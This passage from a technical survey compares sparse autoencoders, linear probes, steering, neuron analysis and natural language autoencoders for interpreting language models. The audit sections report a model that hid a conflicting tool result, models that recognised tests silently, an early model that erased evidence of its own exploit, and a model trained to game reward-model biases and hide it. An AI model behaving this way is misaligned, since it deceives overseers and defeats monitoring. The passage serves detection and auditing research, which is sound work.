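| Average size of change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 | 8 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 36 | 13 |

The selected features changed the margin more than random ones and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.189% versus 0.058%). But they also made an equal number of correct answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-prompt pairs, because the researchers tried five edits on each pair. When the researchers edited the last token instead, random features changed the margin more than the selected ones did.

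Even the larger effect on the margin is weak evidence about errors. Nourbakhsh and colleagues had picked features whose directions point towards answers, so these would be expected to move answers more than random features do. After adjusting for the size of the edits and other differences, they found a clear advantage only for edits to the answer options. The direction of an effect also often changed with the prompt format or answer order. They conclude that the features influence the competition between answers but are not the mechanism behind mistakes.

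*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports ablating 300 features chosen partly because they correlate with correctness. The average effect on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) was 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the best 50 to 300 of them together didn't help either.

Some features do affect what a model does, as the nine features for learning from examples show. Features that cause errors are harder to find because a model can be wrong for many unrelated reasons, and a feature that predicts errors may only indicate that the question is difficult.

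### A validation record for one feature

This invented record shows how a researcher tested a hypothesis about the legal-text feature and what they concluded. The researcher set the passing scores in advance and ran the tests on text that had not been used to find or label the feature.

| Step | Test and pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The feature fires on legal text, and the model uses it to predict legal wording | To be tested |
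| Precision | 200 random firings on web text; at least 80% legal | 90%: pass |
| Recall | 200 tokens from separate legal documents; fires on at least 80% | 45%: fail |
| Near misses | 100 sentences about tennis courts, dog-show judges and grammar; fires on at most 10 | 6: pass |
| Paraphrases | 100 contract clauses that activate the feature, rewritten in plain English; fires on at least 80 | 22: fail |
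| New hypothesis | The feature fires on formal legal wording, such as "pursuant to"; same pass marks on new text | Precision 86%, recall 82%: pass |
| Ablation | Fall in the log-probability of the next word in 200 formal clauses, error term preserved; larger than for any of 50 similar features or 50 random directions | 0.31 against at most 0.09: pass |
| Specificity | Same ablation on 200 news sentences; at most a tenth of the effect | 0.01: pass |
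| Steering | Four strengths; more formal legal phrases as strength rises, in coherent text, and no increase with random directions | Pass at three strengths; text breaks down at the highest |
| Second SAE | Best match in an SAE with another seed; same input and ablation tests | Cosine 0.92, precision 84%, recall 81%, ablation effect 0.27: pass |
| Verdict | | Accept "formal legal wording"; reject "legal text" |

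If the feature were no different from its 50 similar controls, it would still have the largest effect about 2% of the time (1 in 51). A researcher who tests 20 features this way needs about 400 controls for each to keep the overall chance of a false positive near 5%.

When repeating the ablation in a second SAE, researchers should compare more than the average effect, because two ablations can lower the same average by changing different words. Li's measure for matched features avoids this problem. A matched feature in the second SAE barely passes if its effect has the same pattern at half the size.

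If no single feature in the second SAE is a close match, several of its features may together have the same function. Until such a group passes the same tests, the conclusion applies only to the first SAE.

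## When another method does the job better

The validation record for the legal-text feature needed hundreds of labelled examples. A researcher who only wants to find legal text could use the same examples to train a classifier on the language model's activations, without an SAE. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a classifier is usually the better choice when the researcher already knows what to look for. The case for SAEs is stronger when the researcher doesn't know, though newer methods compete with them there too.

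### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse probes trained on SAE features with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or grammatical sentences. The main results use Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs. Each sparse probe is a logistic regression on 16 or 128 features. The ordinary classifiers, including a plain linear probe, use the raw activation at the same token.

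Anyone who tries enough SAE probes will find one that beats other methods by luck. One study therefore simulated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one with the best validation score and uses it on the test set. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

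SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on the same prompts translated into French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase.

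Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share of wins for SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline still used only the last token. When they gave it a learned weighted average over all the tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training), and tested on prompts from other sources with jailbreaks they had held out. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The researchers had expected a probe on a few SAE features to do best there, because it would have less room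 to learn accidental patterns. Single features did much worse than the linear probe, and probes with around 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but fell behind on the new ones.

The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the SAE was losing information. On familiar test prompts, this probe scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe trained on the real activations, but on new prompts it scored 0.048 lower. What the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore mattered more when the probe had to generalise. Further training on chat data reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039.

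However, the SAE had already helped the team clean the data used to train the linear probe. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned them too.

These results are better evidence about whether features are useful than about whether they are real. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give only a small advantage over a linear probe. Harmful intent may also depend on many concepts at once, or on the values of whoever labelled the prompts.

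### Steering towards a known concept

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on the same concepts, 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the judge's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are averages over all four layers:

| Method | Steering score | Detection AUC |
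|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Bad labels explain much of the poor detection score. The concepts came from Neuronpedia labels, so an SAE feature failed whenever its label was wrong. Using 144 labelled examples to pick the feature raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which is only about as good as a classifier that counts words (0.914). Steering didn't improve, which fits the earlier distinction between input and output features.

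The output-score filter described earlier narrows the gap. With it, Arad and colleagues' features scored higher on Gemma 2 9B than ReFT-r1 did on layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but not on layer 20, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. Prompting scored about 1.07 on both layers. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selects features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, and reports that this gave better steering than the output score on all three models tested.

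Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabeled features using the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, matching tags to the features that best predicted them. On several forums, steering with the 50 best matches scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so the better labels probably account for most of the improvement. But the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting still scored best overall, and it scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier targets.

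Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and see it as more useful in research than in products. A prompt can't replace steering for testing what a feature does, but it is the obvious first choice for someone who wants a poem about baseball.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Researchers can use an SAE to find a concept to study, whereas they need a concept and labelled examples before they can train a probe. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses SAEs this way to analyse large collections of text. The method runs each document through a language model with an SAE and records the features, which gives thousands of labelled measurements per document. Suppose a feature labelled "asks for clarification" fires in 180 of 1,000 replies from one chatbot and 60 of 1,000 from another.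 This suggests a hypothesis the researcher may not have considered, that the first chatbot asks for clarification more often, and they can check it by reading the replies.

In one such comparison, Grok 4 clarified ambiguous requests more often than nine other leading models. The paper also tracks how OpenAI's models changed over time and finds "trigger" phrases that the open model Tulu 3 learned from its training data. The SAE method found larger differences between datasets than language models did, at an eighth to a half of the cost.

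Many of the problems in earlier sections matter less when the SAE is a tool for reading text. It makes no difference whether the language model uses the feature or whether another training run would learn it, because the conclusion is about the documents, which people can read. The SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. Smith and colleagues suggest using a small model's SAE to look for faults in a dataset before training a classifier on a larger model. Researchers still need to confirm the finding on documents held back from the search.

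Researchers can sometimes make the same discoveries with simpler methods than sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences and often disagrees with the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Logistic regression also pointed to the mislabelled sentences, although the single feature was more accurate on them. Another feature revealed that the AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team could also have learned this by running a linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and checking where it responded most.

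In these cases, the SAE was mainly more convenient, because its features already had labels and example passages. Its advantage may be larger when two datasets differ in several unrelated ways, because a linear classifier combines all the differences into one direction.

### The case for studying neurons directly

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image model, were interpretable, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that come to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected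 the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative outputs, so Cammarata counts each sign separately. Counted this way, an estimated 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

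Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, tested whether weak neuron activations matter. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the language model's loss by 2.9%. This partly answers the objection that judging a neuron by its strongest activations makes it look tidier than it is, because ignoring the weaker ones does less harm if the model hardly depends on them.

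AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, as it is when testing SAE labels. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

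A neuron can serve several functions and still be interpretable if it serves only one at a time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, an Anthropic Fellows study from November 2026, found neurons making two unrelated contributions at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found many features that nearly duplicate a single neuron, with both the encoder and decoder closely matching it. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these "neuron features" made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations.

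They also argue that neuron features may be the only part of a transcoder that reliably corresponds to the MLP. Their own comparison of seeds complicates this:

| Transcoder width | Features that recur with another seed | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1M | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Over 90% of neuron features recurred at each of these widths, while most other features did not. But in the widest transcoder, slightly more than half of the recurring features were not neuron features, and some of those may represent useful combinations of neurons.

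Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons for each token and trained one linear map to correct the output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though reconstruction was worse, so part of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little effect on predictions. Neurons also matched or beat transcoders at classifying text from a few units.

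Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. The best neuron for each of 1,500 phrases had an average AUC of 0.988, but almost none of these neurons fired most strongly on their phrases. The transcoder features did so for 75.6% of the phrases. Neurons were also harder to interpret when they fired weakly, and few transcoder features matched neurons in early layers.

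These results all concern MLPs. The residual stream has no neurons, so a researcher who wants to know everything a model represents at one point still needs probes, an SAE or something similar. A neuron description needs the same tests of precision, recall and causal effect as a feature label.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but its intermediate code is ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the difference from SAEs as replacing a learned dictionary with English.

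An NLA consists of two language models, both based on the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only the description and predicts the activation. If $z$ is the description and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|_2^2$$

Training starts with Claude's summaries of text, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense when given an activation. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones from which the reconstructor best predicts the activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time. Explained variance rose from 0.3–0.4 after the first stage to 0.6–0.8.

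This loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, for example in their choice of words or the order of paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

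They also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

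#### What NLAs found in audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. During the pre-release audit, NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the answer began. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

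In another case, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. SAE features helped confirm this through an attribution graph, which estimates how the features affect one another and the answer. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

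The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They described 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. With 50 descriptions per response, even a 1% false alarm rate per description would flag about 40% of responses. But in a control set of 50 ordinary coding sessions, they flagged only two, and both were about designing evaluations.

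NLAs have since become common in pre-release audits, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had written, and the NLA described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

The clearest comparison with SAEs comes from a test with a known answer. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to find the root cause of its behavior. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, while an SAE did not reliably help in any setting. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that linked the biases.

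That comparison slightly favours the NLA. Its two models started as copies of the altered Haiku, so they already contained the knowledge the agents were looking for, while the SAE was trained only on activations from general text. But an auditor of a real model would have the same advantage. The layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system.

#### Problems removed and problems added

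With an NLA, the researcher no longer has to choose a width or an L0, shortlist features, write labels or match features between dictionaries. The researcher still has to choose a layer and test every conclusion.

The main new problem is that an NLA's description can contain made-up details. It might name a particular chronicle when describing a passage about Korean historical records, even though the passage never mentions that chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown. SAEs have fewer ways to introduce false information because each feature's strength is a simple function of the activation.

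A verbaliser might also guess the surrounding text and describe that, a problem known as text inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such methods. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately and comparing the original reconstructor with an independently trained one. If a description works only with the original reconstructor, the verbaliser and that reconstructor may share a private code.

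NLAs take so much compute that they are practical only for short stretches of text. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100s. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA can be reused without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model tested. The paper's NLA method did not match the best methods for detecting a harmful change from fine-tuning, though it beat a method that uses only the model's outputs.

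### Where the laboratories stand

After the harmful-intent study and similar results elsewhere, Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs and doubted that the method would transform interpretability. About nine months later, the company released Gemma Scope 2, a much larger suite than the first. The two decisions are compatible because they had said SAEs were worth keeping for exploring mysterious failures, and a public suite lets other researchers do that without paying for the training.

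Anthropic uses several methods side by side. Its audit of Opus 4.6 combined NLAs with SAE features, and its June 2026 update introduced the turn-averaged SAE, a variant from its Fellows programme. The company's public evidence is mostly case studies, which show that a tool can help with an investigation but not how often it does.

Others still expect better or larger SAEs to close the gap. One argument for larger SAEs is that existing ones lack features for many rare concepts, as Templeton and colleagues found with London boroughs. The probing results offer little support so far, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made little difference to their probes and that newer designs brought a slight improvement that could be due to chance. Still, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the same research, describes pursuing a more ambitious version of SAEs as reasonable,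 as long as people don't confuse that hope with confidence in the current ones.

### Which tool for which task

| Task | First choice | What an SAE can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | Linear probe on labelled examples | Signs of accidental patterns in the examples |
| Monitor every token of a deployed model | Linear probe | Signals for concepts without labelled examples, after testing |
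| Make a model write about a topic | Prompting, then fine-tuning | A causal test of a particular feature |
| Find unexpected differences between collections of text | SAE features | The main tool; confirm on held-back documents |
| Trace a computation through MLPs | Neurons in later layers | Transcoders for early layers and specific phrases |
| Explain odd behaviour in one transcript | An NLA, if one exists for the model | Independent evidence for or against its descriptions |
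| Explore a model that has a public suite but no NLA | SAE features | The main tool; test each label before relying on it |
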